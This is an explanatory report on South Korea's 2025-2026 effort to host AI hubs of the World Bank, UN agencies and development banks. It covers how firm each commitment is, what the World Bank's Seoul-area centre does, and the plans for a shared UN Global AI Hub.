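# South Korea's Plan to Host AI Hubs of the World Bank, UN Agencies and Development Banks

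## What did Korea announce in April 2026?

South Korea's government wants international organisations to run part of their work on artificial intelligence (AI) from offices in Korea. It has approached United Nations (UN) agencies, such as the World Health Organization, and development banks, such as the World Bank. Ministers hope the offices will help poorer countries use AI and bring Korean technology firms closer to the projects these organisations fund. More than a dozen organisations have declared support since October 2025. By early December 2026, only one of the planned centres, the World Bank's, was open.

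In April 2026 Koo Yun-cheol, then finance minister and deputy prime minister, said the World Bank had set up an AI hub in Korea. Koo said six UN agencies, the Asian Development Bank (ADB) and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) had agreed to place AI hubs there, and that Korea would ask the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) to do the same.

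Koo had already argued in a speech in Seoul on 29 September 2025 that Korea should host a UN headquarters for AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Koo Yoonchul* (2025). By April 2026 he could name partners, though what they had agreed to varied widely.

### The Washington meetings

According to the itinerary in Asia Business Daily (2026), Koo left Seoul on the evening of 13 April, briefed investors in New York the next day, and then went to Washington for a meeting of finance ministers from the G20, a group of major economies, on 16 and 17 April. The IMF and the World Bank were holding their spring meetings in Washington at the same time, so the heads of most of the organisations Korea was courting were also there.

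AI hubs were a minor theme of the trip. At a briefing for Korean reporters on 15 April, Koo talked about growth, the exchange rate and supply chains. Asia Business Daily's account, *G20 Press Briefing Held in Washington, D.C. on the 15th*, does not mention the hubs. His written submission to the IMF's steering committee, *Statement by Mr. Koo* (Koo, 2026), does not mention them either. He was writing for fifteen countries, including Australia, New Zealand and several Pacific island states, so it was an unlikely place for a Korean bid.

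He made the case in one-to-one meetings instead. On 16 April Koo told Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, that Korea planned to gather the AI and digital offices of the UN and the development banks in one country to create a "Global AI Hub". He also presented it as a platform for Korean AI companies to expand abroad, Asia Business Daily (2026) reported. The two men discussed blockchain projects and a campus where young people from developing countries would study AI. Financial News' *Koo Yun-cheol* (2026) gives a similar account of the plan. Banga promises nothing in either report beyond the centre the bank already had in Korea.

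The IDB went further when its president, Ilan Goldfajn, signed a memorandum with Koo the same day for an AI cooperation office in Korea, due in 2027. Koo asked the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank in Beijing, only for closer cooperation and more posts for Koreans.

On 17 April, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, expressed strong interest in the Global AI Hub and agreed to explore ways of working with Korea on AI skills in vulnerable countries, Asia Business Daily reported. Her response leaves open whether the IMF would put staff in Korea. Koo also met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The US Treasury's readout of the conversation mentions the subject only in a clause about South Korea's efforts to be "a global Artificial Intelligence hub", which could refer to data centres and chip plants as well as UN offices.

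### The organisations

A multilateral development bank is owned jointly by many governments. It borrows cheaply on financial markets because its member governments back it, and lends the money to developing countries for things like roads, power grids and schools. It also gives grants and advice. The World Bank lends across the world, the ADB in Asia and the Pacific, and the IDB in Latin America and the Caribbean. The EBRD began in 1991 with the former communist countries of Europe and has since expanded to North Africa and elsewhere. Countries want to host such a bank because its projects lead to contracts.

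The IMF lends to governments that have run short of foreign currency, monitors its members' economies, and trains officials in finance ministries and central banks, but it does not finance roads or computer systems. In his submission to the steering committee, Koo asked the IMF to include AI in its economic advice to countries, alongside climate and financial innovation, and to help spread the benefits of AI more widely. An IMF office in Korea would therefore probably teach and advise, with few projects for Korean firms to join.

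The six UN agencies are a mixed group:

- The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets labour standards, and employers and unions vote in it beside governments.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards for networks.
- The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates public health.
- The International Organization for Migration (IOM) assists migrants and advises governments on migration.
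- The World Food Programme (WFP) delivers food in emergencies.
- The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs development projects through offices in most poorer countries.

The ILO, ITU and WHO each have their own founding treaty and member states that pay regular dues. The WFP and UNDP rely on voluntary contributions. All six agencies have their own heads and budgets, so no one at the UN can promise Korea an office on behalf of them all.

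### From letter of intent to open office

An international office usually comes into being through a series of steps, and the obligations grow along the way.

| Step | What happens | What it commits the parties to |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Both sides sign a statement that they wish to cooperate | Normally nothing in law; either side can drop the idea at the price of some embarrassment |
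| Memorandum of understanding | They write down the plan in more detail, often with a target date | Usually still nothing enforceable, though officials now have a task and a deadline |
| Host country agreement | The government and the organisation settle the office's legal status, immunities, tax treatment and working conditions | Binding obligations under international law |
| Funding | The government, the organisation or both put up money, often through a trust fund that the organisation manages | The sums in the agreement; later years depend on later budgets |
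| Staff | The organisation creates posts and fills them | The organisation's own people, whom it can also move away again |
| Opening | The office starts work | Running costs for as long as it lasts |

The order can vary. Money sometimes comes before a legal agreement, and an organisation that already has an office in the country may have little left to negotiate.

The IDB's case shows how slowly the early steps can go. Koo and Goldfajn signed a letter of intent on 27 October 2025, agreeing to "pursue" an AI hub, according to the Korean finance ministry's summary, *DPM Koo Meets with IDB President Ilan Goldfajn* (MOEF, 2025). IDB described the hub at the time as "to be established" and announced $20 million in new grants for technology and innovation, part of it for the launch. Yet that same day Prime Minister Kim Min-seok spoke of the hub as already "launched", according to The Korea Times'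 *IDB Group to set up AI hub in Seoul* (2025). The memorandum in Washington followed almost six months later, with the opening still about a year away.

Korea and the ADB had not yet signed even a memorandum when Koo listed the bank among those that had agreed. Koo signed it on 3 May 2026 at the bank's annual meeting in Samarkand, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Koo Yooncheol Signs MOU with ADB to Establish AI Innovation Center* (2026). It provides for a Center for AI Innovation and Development (CAID) in Korea. On 11 November, the government and the ADB signed a trust fund agreement to support AI projects in developing countries and the operation of the centre, which had yet to be established, according to 오 (2026), in *韓·ADB, AI 신탁기금 공여 협정...한국 들어설 AI센터 운영 지원*.

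Only the World Bank had reached the last step by April. Its Global Digital Knowledge Center (Digital Knowledge Center for short) opened on 1 December 2025 (World Bank, 2025). Korean officials mean this centre when they refer to the World Bank's AI hub. Koo was right that the bank had set it up, but it is small. Slides from World Bank (2026) show that in May it was still recruiting toward a target of eight staff.

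The six UN agencies had made the weakest commitment. Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026) reported that the letter, signed in Geneva on 17 March 2026, recorded "their willingness to cooperate" on establishing a Global AI Hub. The letter concerned one shared hub, so saying that six agencies would place "hubs" in Korea overstated both the number of offices and the firmness of the promise. The hub also had no site. In April the National Assembly passed a supplementary budget that included 500 million won for choosing one, according to 박 (2026), *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화*, in the newspaper ETNews. This was about $330,000 at that month's exchange rate of around 1,500 won to the dollar, which was enough to run a selection process but far too little to construct a building.

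Koo used "agreed" to describe an unenforceable letter about a shared centre, a memorandum with a target year, and an ADB plan whose memorandum was still unsigned. A host country agreement, a budget or a job advertisement would be better evidence that a hub will exist.

A ceremony in Seoul on 21 May 2026 launched a vision for the Global AI Hub, but the hub had no office yet. ITU took part and recorded the event on its website as the *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (ITU, 2026). On 19 October, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told ministers and vice-ministers from some 50 countries that Korea would launch the hub soon, according to the ZDNet Korea article *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시* (박, 2026).

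### Three projects with similar names

News reports and speeches often run together three separate projects.

In the strict sense, the Global AI Hub is the shared centre that the government plans with the UN agencies. In March, the government described it as a platform where UN bodies would work with Korea's public and private sectors on AI-based solutions to global problems (Gokce, 2026, *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with 6 UN Agencies*). The Ministry of Science and ICT signed the Geneva letter for Korea and leads the site selection with a public agency for digital policy.

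The bank AI hubs are offices or centres of individual development banks: the World Bank's Digital Knowledge Center, the ADB's planned CAID and the IDB's planned cooperation office. The finance ministry negotiates these one bank at a time. In September, Koo and the president of the African Development Bank also signed a letter of intent for a Korea-Africa AI hub (allAfrica, *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub*, 2026).

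Korean officials have helped to blur the distinction between the shared hub and the banks' own offices. When Koo described the plan to Banga, he used "Global AI Hub" for the UN and bank offices together. Nine UN bodies and five development banks also took part in the May ceremony. One of the banks was the EBRD, which Koo had said only weeks earlier that Korea would approach. Digital Today's *South Korea declares global AI hub vision with nine international organisations* reported that Koo presented a plan at the ceremony to link the participating organisations. The banks can thus support the shared hub and still keep separate offices, and a bank's name on the declaration does not show that it will open an office.

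Korea is pursuing the Asia-Pacific AI centre separately, through APEC, a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific whose leaders met in Gyeongju, Korea, in autumn 2025. APEC includes the United States, China and Japan but no African or South Asian country, so a centre for its members would serve fewer countries than the UN agencies do. Progress on the centre would not show that the WHO or the ADB has moved staff to Korea.

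### Timeline

In the second half of 2026, local governments began to compete for the UN hub. Goyang, a city next to Seoul, set up a task force for its bid. Asia Business Daily's *Goyang City to Pursue Hosting of UN Global AI Hub* (2026) put the final choice of site at the end of 2026 or early 2027.

Koo was still finance minister on 9 September, but Lee Hyoung-il held the post by 20 October. That day, a three-day World Bank summit on AI and digital technology opened in Seoul with about 900 people from 160 countries, according to 김 (2026), in *세계은행 AI·디지털 서밋 첫 서울 개최…160개국 900명 집결*. Lee kept to the policy. He credited the Digital Knowledge Center with a leading role, according to 서 (2026), in *이형일 "韓 경험·역량 바탕 개도국 AI 전환 파트너 될 것*. He also promised Korean help in building a global "AI basic society", according to The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'*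 (2026). The government uses this term for a society in which everyone has access to AI and shares its benefits.

- 27 October 2025: Korea and the IDB sign a letter of intent that includes an AI hub in Korea.
- 1 December 2025: The World Bank opens the Digital Knowledge Center.
- 17 March 2026: Six UN agencies sign a letter of intent in Geneva on a shared Global AI Hub.
- April 2026: The National Assembly passes a budget with 500 million won for choosing the hub's site.
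- 16 April 2026: Koo presents the hub plan to Banga and signs a memorandum with the IDB.
- 17 April 2026: Georgieva expresses interest on behalf of the IMF, without promising an office.
- 3 May 2026: Korea and the ADB sign a memorandum on CAID.
- 21 May 2026: Nine UN bodies and five development banks join the declaration of the hub's vision in Seoul.
- August 2026: Goyang prepares its bid to host the hub.
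- 9 September 2026: Korea and the African Development Bank sign a letter of intent on a Korea-Africa AI hub.
- 19 October 2026: The science minister says that the Global AI Hub will launch soon.
- 20 October 2026: The World Bank's AI and digital summit opens in Seoul.
- 11 November 2026: Korea and the ADB sign a trust fund agreement to support CAID.
- Early December 2026: The Global AI Hub has not yet opened.

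## What does the World Bank's centre in Korea do?

When Koo spoke in April 2026, the only hub operating was the World Bank's Digital Knowledge Center. It is a small unit inside the Bank's existing Korean office. It advises developing countries on digital technology, including AI, trains their officials and offers grants for pilot projects. Other departments of the Bank make the loans. In its first year the centre recruited staff, invited proposals for grants and planned training courses. By early December 2026 the Bank had published no results from any country the centre had helped.

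### How the centre began

Korea and the Bank announced the plan in Seoul on 6 December 2024, according to the World Bank's *Sharing the Republic of Korea's digital transformation with the world* (2024). They wanted to pass on what Korea had learned from digitising its economy and public services, including to low-income countries, where the digital divide is widest.

The Korea–World Bank Global Digital Knowledge Center opened on 1 December 2025 with a ceremony at a Seoul hotel. About 100 people attended, most of them from Korean public bodies, companies and universities, according to the finance ministry's press release, *세계은행 글로벌 디지털 지식센터 한국에 개소* (기획재정부, 2025). The centre is in Songdo, a business district of Incheon, west of Seoul. The World Bank's brochure for the centre gives the same address as the Bank's Korean office, on the 37th floor of an office tower.

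That office dates from 2013, which probably made the centre much easier to open than a hub for an organisation with no base in Korea. The finance ministry said the centre reports to the Bank's vice-presidency for East Asia and the Pacific. Its target of eight staff is small even compared with the Korean office as a whole, which had 34 in May 2026, according to *Korea's Knowledge Partnership with World Bank Group* (Allford, 2026). Of these, 26 worked for the Bank's main lending arm, five for the arm that invests in private companies and three for the arm that insures investors.

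Allford, then the Bank's country manager for Korea, also listed a trust fund for "Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence" with Korea as its only donor. This fund probably pays for the centre, since the Korean office hosts the fund and its purpose matches the centre's work. Neither Allford's slides nor the press releases that the Bank and the ministry issued at the launch give the fund's size, so it is hard to tell how many pilot projects the centre can afford each year.

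The Bank has similar units elsewhere, including one for infrastructure and cities in Singapore, one for water in India, and one for financial technology and online government in Austria. The finance ministry's press release lists the Austrian centre but calls the Korean one the Bank's only digital think tank, a claim that depends on a narrow definition of "digital".

### Is it an AI hub?

AI is only part of the centre's work. Its three areas are digital infrastructure, online public services and the digital economy. The finance ministry gave examples of projects in each:

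- **Infrastructure:** extending broadband, making devices and data cheaper, and setting rules for the use of data.
- **Public services:** building digital identity and payment systems, putting health or farming services online, and protecting personal data.
- **Digital economy:** helping small businesses adopt digital tools, expanding online trade and training workers.

None of these examples is specifically an AI project. The ministry described AI as a theme across all three areas, while the World Bank's *New Korea-based Center to Promote Innovation, Job Creation and Inclusive Digital Growth* (2025) promised work "with AI at the heart of every initiative".

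The centre's name has since moved closer to the label that Korean officials use. By May 2026 the Bank was calling it the Global AI and Digital Knowledge Center, as in the title of a talk by one of its economists, *Scaling Digital Impact Through Global AI and Digital Knowledge Center* (Choi, 2026). The talk lists the same three areas of work as before. The Bank also added "AI" to the name of its annual technology conference. Choi's slides still call it the Global Digital Summit, but by October it had become the Global AI and Digital Summit.

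The centre did add some AI work under its new name. It planned an AI Academy for October and a July cybersecurity course with the Korea Internet & Security Agency. But a country could still get the hub's help with identity cards or broadband without using AI.

The broad remit suits the countries the centre serves. Choi (2026) pointed out in a second set of slides, *Small AI to Big AI*, that neither simple AI applications nor advanced data centres can work without reliable electricity and internet. The Bank therefore emphasises "small AI", meaning compact models that do one narrow job and can run on a phone or laptop, often offline. A farmer might photograph a sick plant and get a likely diagnosis without an internet connection.

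Choi described Korea's own policy, by contrast, as centred on "Big AI", the large models that need huge amounts of data and computing power. The government wants Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and a country with patchy electricity cannot copy that plan. The Korean lessons in Choi's slides are therefore mostly about how to organise a government. One example is the National AI Committee, which draws up the national plan, coordinates ministries and allocates the AI budget. A poorer country could set up a similar committee cheaply, but its ministries would have to be willing to follow the committee's decisions.

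### From a request to a loan

The World Bank (2025) lists the centre's tools as research and policy guides, training, meetings between governments and companies, and competitive grants for pilots. The Bank does not set out one complete procedure, but this list, the ministry's press release and Choi's slides together suggest roughly how a project should progress. Suppose a government wants farmers to be able to prove their identity online when they apply for subsidies.

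1. **Request.** The government raises the problem with the Bank's staff for its country, probably during talks about a loan. The centre's grants go to work connected with current or planned lending, so a country with no such project may find it hard to get one.
2. **Diagnosis.** Bank staff work out what is missing. For an AI project, Choi suggests checking skills, data, internet connections and devices. Officials would ask, for instance, whether they have usable data in local languages and which devices people already own.
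3. **Selection.** A committee from the Bank's East Asia and digital vice-presidencies chooses which projects the centre will support.
4. **Matching.** The centre looks for Korean institutions with relevant experience. Its public partners include the finance and science ministries, the National Information Society Agency, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency and the privacy regulator. For companies, Choi mentions an "AI solution depository", which appears to be a catalogue of products.
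5. **Advice or pilot.** Korean experts and Bank staff help write a plan, train officials or test the system on a small scale.
6. **Loan or project.** If the test goes well, the government can borrow from the Bank to build the system nationwide. Companies from many countries can usually compete for the contracts, so a Korean firm that helped with the pilot would have no guarantee of winning the larger job.

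The finance ministry said the centre would act as an incubator for all of the Bank's digital and AI projects. That seems unlikely, because the centre has eight people and the Bank works in more than 100 countries. They could more plausibly help with a few projects at a time and write guides for the rest.

The Bank has not published an example of a project that has gone through the centre from request to loan. The centre was still inviting proposals for innovation grants in May 2026, so any pilots from that round would have had only a few months to run by December.

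The Korea-World Bank Partnership Facility, an older Korean fund at the Bank that also uses money from the finance ministry, gives an idea of the early steps. The World Bank says the facility tries to align its grants closely with the Bank's lending. According to a World Bank list of approved proposals, the facility gave $600,000 for studies to prepare Digital CASA in Uzbekistan, part of a regional programme to improve internet connections, and $750,000 for a city data platform in Colombo, Sri Lanka.

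Grants of this size can pay for studies, designs and small trials, but a national network costs far more. A grant to prepare a network is not evidence that anyone later got a better connection. If the centre's innovation grants are similar, their value will depend on what governments and investors pay for afterwards.

Sangbu Kim, the Bank's vice president for digital matters and the first Korean to reach that rank there, told reporters in April 2025 that private investors, rather than governments, pay for most digital infrastructure. In the same interview (*Sangbu Kim, WB Vice President*, The Asia Business Daily), he named Egypt and Saudi Arabia as countries working with Korea on online government. That cooperation began before the centre opened, so it is not one of the centre's results.

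### The AI campus and the blockchain projects

In April, Koo and Banga discussed blockchain projects and an AI campus for young people from developing countries, both of which went beyond the centre's existing work. A blockchain keeps shared records on many computers so that no single participant can secretly change them.

Both ideas were vague. The Asia Business Daily's *Proposing G20-Level Cooperation for Supply Chain Stability and Economic Recovery* gave no site, student numbers or budget for the campus, and did not specify what the blockchain projects would do.

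Banga met Koo's successor, Lee Hyoung-il, in Seoul on 19 October. They discussed how to share Korea's AI experience with developing countries, how Korean nuclear technology could supply those countries with power, and how to create jobs for young people. The Korea Herald's account of the meeting mentions neither the campus nor blockchain. Officials may still be working on both, but there is no public sign that either has moved beyond discussion.

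The centre's AI Academy is a separate project. It trains government policymakers, whereas the campus would teach young people.

### The summit in Seoul

The Bank's Global AI and Digital Summit ran from 19 to 22 October 2026. The Bank had held the summit every year since 2024, but never before outside the United States. Korea's finance and science ministries co-hosted it. Attendance was by invitation, though the Bank streamed some sessions online.

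The summit began with a meeting of ministers and vice-ministers from about 50 countries, including India, Kenya and Mongolia. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon chaired the meeting with Sangbu Kim and said that the Global AI Hub would open soon. The theme was moving from plans to action, and the agenda covered wider digital access, AI in public services, and the conditions that AI businesses need to grow. According to 박, the ministers also discussed computing infrastructure, skilled workers, privacy and reliability. They agreed that countries should cooperate more closely so that developing countries and vulnerable people do not miss out.

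A two-day policy forum followed, and a good deal of its public programme was about small AI. The World Bank's *Global AI and Digital Summit* (2026) lists a session on the subject with Banga, Nigeria's digital minister and the founders or heads of two technology companies. The next day, ministers from Togo and Indonesia were due to join the Bank's chief economist, Michael Kremer, to discuss what AI could do for developing economies. The Bank had also organised a competition on 3 and 4 October for teams building small AI tools, and the winners were to present their work in Seoul.

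For the last day, the organisers planned visits to Korea's state water company and a large university hospital near Seoul. Such visits suit the centre's purpose because an official considering buying a hospital records system can watch one in use and ask the staff what went wrong when they installed it.

Lee pledged a global "AI basic society" on 20 October. He also told the summit that Korea was working with six development banks, including the World Bank, on a hub that would bring their AI centres together. The Korea Herald reports no sum of money or deadline for either promise, and 박 reports none for the ministers' agreement of 19 October. These public commitments were general, though companies and governments may have made private deals in Seoul.

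### What would count as a result

The summit drew about 900 people, which the finance ministry called a record for the event. Attendance, courses, visits and grant proposals are easy to count. These counts show that the centre and its partners are busy, but not whether ministers who visit Seoul change anything at home.

Choi gives the example of Plantix, an app that identifies crop diseases from photographs for farmers in India, whose effects have been hard to measure beyond figures such as the number of users. Plantix has no stated link to the centre, but the centre will have the same problem with its own pilots unless it records how well each service worked before the pilot began.

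In *World Bank and South Korea* (2025), Lee Byung-jong, a professor at Sookmyung Women's University in Seoul, called the centre "a high-stakes experiment" for both Korea and the Bank. Lee thought an earlier Korean fund for green growth had shown promise by turning Korean expertise into pilot projects, but that Korea still needed more tangible successes as a donor. Lee also thought the Bank needed new success stories, because private finance and rival lenders such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank were challenging its traditional role. Both partners therefore have a reason to present the centre as a success early.

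The names of the projects that won grants, and the amounts they received, would be stronger evidence. An evaluation of a pilot, or a loan whose documents credit the centre's advice, would be stronger still. But a loan would show only that a government had decided to build something. To know whether the centre had helped anyone, the Bank would have to check whether farmers got their subsidies faster or patients got better care.

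## What have the UN agencies agreed to?

The UN agencies have agreed to help Korea plan one shared Global AI Hub. Six signed a letter of intent in March 2026, and nine joined a public declaration in May. Published accounts of the two documents mention no promise of money, staff or office space from any agency. The World Bank could open its centre in Songdo by itself, inside an office it already had, but several organisations have to agree with Korea and one another on who will run the UN hub and what it will do first.

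### The letter signed in Geneva

Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, signed the letter for Korea on 17 March. Representatives of the ILO, IOM, ITU, WHO, WFP and UNDP signed for the agencies. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok, who was touring the United States and Switzerland to promote the hub, attended the ceremony. Beforehand he met three agency heads: Gilbert Houngbo of the ILO, Amy Pope of the IOM and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus of the WHO. According to Diplomacy Beyond, Kim's office said all three supported the plan and would stay in close touch about the details.

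The letter is not binding and leaves the hub's governance, structure and funding for later talks. It also does not settle what immunities the staff would have or how independently of the government they could work, according to Breeze in Busan's *South Korea's UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026). The article suggests that Korea might get something smaller than a headquarters, such as a training platform, a regional office for carrying out projects, or several functions at different sites.

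The letter concerns one shared hub, so neither the WHO nor the ILO agreed to set up its own operation in Korea, such as a WHO office for medical AI or a relocated team of the ILO's automation researchers from Geneva. An agency could take part by sending a few specialists or by joining projects from its own headquarters.

An agency head can sign such a letter fairly easily, but usually needs member governments or donors to pay for a new office. This may be why Korea has also been seeking support from governments. In July, the science, finance and foreign ministries explained the hub to diplomats from more than 60 countries (이, 2026, *정부, 주한 외교단에 '글로벌 AI 허브' 합동 브리핑…60여개국 참석*). ZDNet Korea reported that Ryu promoted it again on 7 October at a lunch for ambassadors from 22 countries, including China, India and Sweden.

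Korean officials are proud of how fast the talks went. A senior UN official reportedly told the team of Cha Ji-ho, a ruling-party lawmaker who helped negotiate, that the UN had never signed an agreement together so quickly. The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026) contrasts the few months these talks took with the several years that UN negotiations can take just to review articles of agreement. But lawyers go through every clause of such articles because they bind the parties, and have much less to argue about in a letter of intent.

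### The declaration in Seoul

On 21 May, at the ceremony in Seoul, three more agencies joined the original six:

- The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) monitors the state of the environment and helps governments negotiate and carry out environmental agreements.
- The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) protects people who have fled war or persecution.
- The UN Children's Fund (UNICEF) works on children's health, schooling and safety.

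The declaration's aim is to use AI against shared problems, including climate change, disease, hunger and the plight of refugees. The March group had no environmental agency and none whose main job is to protect refugees, and the newcomers filled those gaps. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, is still missing. That is a little surprising, since Kim told the Swiss president in March that the hub would advance discussion of technology, rules and education, and UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

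Five development banks also took part: the World Bank, the ADB, the IDB, the EBRD and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration. Koo proposed that the UN hub would find out what countries need, then develop and test solutions, while the banks' own AI hubs would help finance larger projects. That financing could keep a pilot going after its first grant, if a government wanted to borrow and a bank agreed to lend.

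The government, the agencies and the banks said they would form working groups to draft a plan in phases, and would keep permanent communication channels open. Digital Today gives no deadline for the plan and does not say who would lead the groups. The groups have a lot to decide, because climate, health, food, jobs and refugees cover much of the UN's work. A small hub that started on all five at once would probably have too few specialists for each.

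### The hub's three roles

The partners want the hub to work on policy and standards, to help organisations share what they have, and to build tools.

**Policy and standards.** The hub would encourage developing countries to adopt AI and would write technical standards and guidelines. For example, it might draft a list of questions for a health ministry to ask before buying software that reads X-rays. The ministry could use the list straight away, but formal standards would take longer. The hub could draft them, but the members of bodies such as the ILO and the ITU have to approve them.

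Other countries may look closely at draft standards. Cha told The Asia Business Daily that designing global standards with the UN agencies would create opportunities for Korean AI companies. A standard can be good for users and also suit the firms that helped shape it, so it will matter whether companies and experts from other countries can help draft it.

**Sharing data, models and examples.** The UN already catalogues its AI work in the UN AI Resource Hub, an online portal that covers more than 785 activities by 55 UN bodies, according to ITU's *AI for Good Member States Briefing* (2026). Another list of projects would add little. Sharing the data and models themselves would be more useful but much harder.

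If a UNHCR list of refugees reached the government they had fled, people could die. The agencies could limit the danger by sharing only statistics that do not identify anyone. They could also use federated learning, in which each agency trains a copy of the same model on its own computers. The agencies then combine the changes to the model, and the records stay where they are. However, an attacker can sometimes work out facts about individuals from a trained model. The agencies would need common privacy rules before they exchanged anything sensitive.

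The hub would also develop models and software and test them in real settings. Developers could run early tests in Korea's modern hospitals, ports and public offices. But a tool that works with a Korean hospital's electronic records may be useless in a clinic that keeps its records on paper. Someone would have to test it again in the country that wants it, with the staff who would use it every day.

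### A plan in two stages

The Korean negotiators proposed doing this work in two stages, The Asia Business Daily reported. First, the UN would build a joint AI platform with its own specialist staff. Then each agency would apply AI to its own projects. This seems sensible because AI specialists are expensive, and nine agencies would otherwise compete for them and build many of the same things.

Officials also told the newspaper that the agencies had no AI experts of their own, and that rivalry among them and the suspension of US funding had kept the UN from paying proper attention to AI. This is overstated, since the hundreds of activities in the UN's own catalogue required people who understood AI, and Breeze in Busan notes that the WFP already has a strategy for using AI in logistics and food security. A shared team could still reduce duplication, but an agency with a working system has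 less reason to wait for the joint platform or replace its own software with it.

A hypothetical job-forecasting project can illustrate the two stages, using a real database and a real Korean service. The ILO runs ILOSTAT, a public database with 260 million data points and more than 900 labour market indicators, according to a presentation on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. ILOSTAT is not an AI system, but Korea's public employment service uses AI, including for interviews. Houngbo called the Korean approach an excellent example for developing countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Kim Younghoon Proposes Expanded Labor Cooperation in AI Era* (2026).

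Suppose a labour ministry in a low-income country can afford to train 5,000 young people and wants to know which skills employers will need in two years.

In the first stage, specialists at the hub would combine the ILO's statistics with other data, such as the IOM's figures on workers who leave the country or return. They would train a model on this data to forecast how many people each occupation will employ, then test it on the latest two years of data, which they would leave out of the training. They would also compare the model with a simple rule, such as assuming that each occupation will keep growing at last year's rate. The ministry would need the model only if it predicted better than the simple rule. In that case, the WHO could adapt the same code to forecast shortages of nurses.

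In the second stage, the ILO would use the model in its own work with the ministry. Local employers and unions would check the forecasts against what they know and would probably find large gaps. In many poorer countries, most people work on family farms, in street trade or in other jobs without a contract. Payroll records and online job advertisements miss most of them. A system designed around Korean records could therefore steer the training money toward office jobs in the capital, even if more young people could earn a living repairing motorbikes or irrigation pumps. The ILO would have to add local surveys and adjust the model.

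The ministry would then choose the courses. A year or two later, it could check whether the trainees had found work more often than people on courses chosen in the usual way. If they had, a development bank might lend the money for a national service.

The second stage also looks like the weakest part of the design. Even if the hub's specialists build and publish a good forecasting model, the ILO might lack the staff or money to use it in more than one or two countries. The working groups would have to budget for using the tools as well as making them.

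### What the agencies want

The agencies' public statements are friendly but general. The table lists their positions and the areas where AI might help them. The last column follows Breeze in Busan's analysis for the six agencies that signed in March and is inferred from the usual work of the other three.

| Agency | Joined | Public position | Where AI might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | March | Ready to take part; wants good jobs and a "human-centred" transition | Retraining workers and coping with automation |
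| IOM | March | Its head backed the plan in March and spoke at the May ceremony | Migration data and identity systems |
| ITU | March | Wants to keep unequal access to AI from deepening inequality | Networks and technical standards |
| WHO | March | Its head backed the plan in March | Health systems and the safe use of medical AI |
| WFP | March | Signed the letter and joined the declaration | Food deliveries and food security |
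| UNDP | March | Its head promised cooperation at the May ceremony | Public administration and development projects |
| UNEP | May | Joined the declaration | Tracking pollution and environmental damage |
| UNHCR | May | Joined the declaration | Planning services for refugees |
| UNICEF | May | Joined the declaration | Children's health and schooling |

The ILO has been the most forthcoming. Houngbo met President Lee Jae-myung the day after the ceremony and said the ILO was ready to participate actively and saw uses for AI in labour, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Tells ILO Director-General*. He also thanked Korea for its contributions, which are among the ILO's ten largest, and Lee asked him to make good use of talented Koreans. Houngbo had good reason to be polite to a major donor, so his remarks are only modest evidence of what the ILO will do. But he raised the hub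 again in June, telling Korea's labour minister that he hoped it would deepen their cooperation, according to Herald Business' *Meeting held on sidelines of 114th ILO Conference in Geneva*.

The ITU has spent decades trying to connect poorer countries, and its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, presented the hub mainly as a response to unequal access. She warned at the ceremony that "unchecked AI divides risk becoming AI-driven inequalities", according to the ITU. In a separate meeting that day, she and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, agreed that wider internet access and the safe use of AI were important challenges.

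UNDP also leads the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome, together with Italy's industry ministry. The hub opened in 2025 and brings companies from the G7 countries and Africa together on AI projects, according to UNDP's *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub*. That experience could be useful in Korea, but UNDP will have to decide which hub each project belongs to.

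English versions of Korean reports on these statements can get names wrong. Digital Today's English article names Achim Steiner as the UNDP head who spoke in Seoul, but the Korean name beside it is that of Alexander De Croo, who now runs the agency. The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baekgang Hoon Discusses Expanding Cooperation with ITU Secretary-General* gets Bae's name wrong in more than one way. APEC (2025) gives it as Kyunghoon Bae.

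### Who would lead the hub?

Korean officials have sometimes described the hub in terms that go well beyond the agencies' own. A week before the Geneva signing, Kim's government set up a task force to create and host the headquarters of a platform that would coordinate AI matters across UN agencies, according to MLex's *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues* (2026). That would mean having some say in what the agencies do, but what they signed is closer to the more modest aim of working together on shared projects.

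It is also unclear who would be in charge. Koo said at the May ceremony that international organisations would lead the hub. The next day, Houngbo spoke of an initiative "led by Korea", and in October ZDNet Korea also described the government as leading it. Later that month, Bae described it as a joint platform of the Korean government and international organisations, 박 reported. These descriptions may refer to different stages, with Korea leading the preparations and the agencies running the hub once it opens. Who leads will matter when someone has to choose projects, hire a director or decide who may see the data.

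In June, Korea's labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, told the ILO's annual conference that Korea would set up the hub with international organisations and development banks to lead discussions on labour issues, according to SBS Star's *Labor Minister Kim Younghoon at ILO Conference*. Delegates already debate labour standards at the conference every year, so they would probably welcome research and working examples from the hub more than a rival forum.

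The largest difference concerns staff. In June, ETNews described the core of the plan as bringing the UN agencies' AI functions to Korea. In November, *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범* (김, 2026) described a campus where staff of international organisations would be permanently stationed. The agency heads have praised the hub and offered to cooperate, but in their reported remarks none has offered to move an AI team. If each agency sent two or three people, the hub could still run joint projects, but it would be a small shared office, and most of the UN's AI work would stay where it is.

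## Which other development banks have agreed, and what about the IMF?

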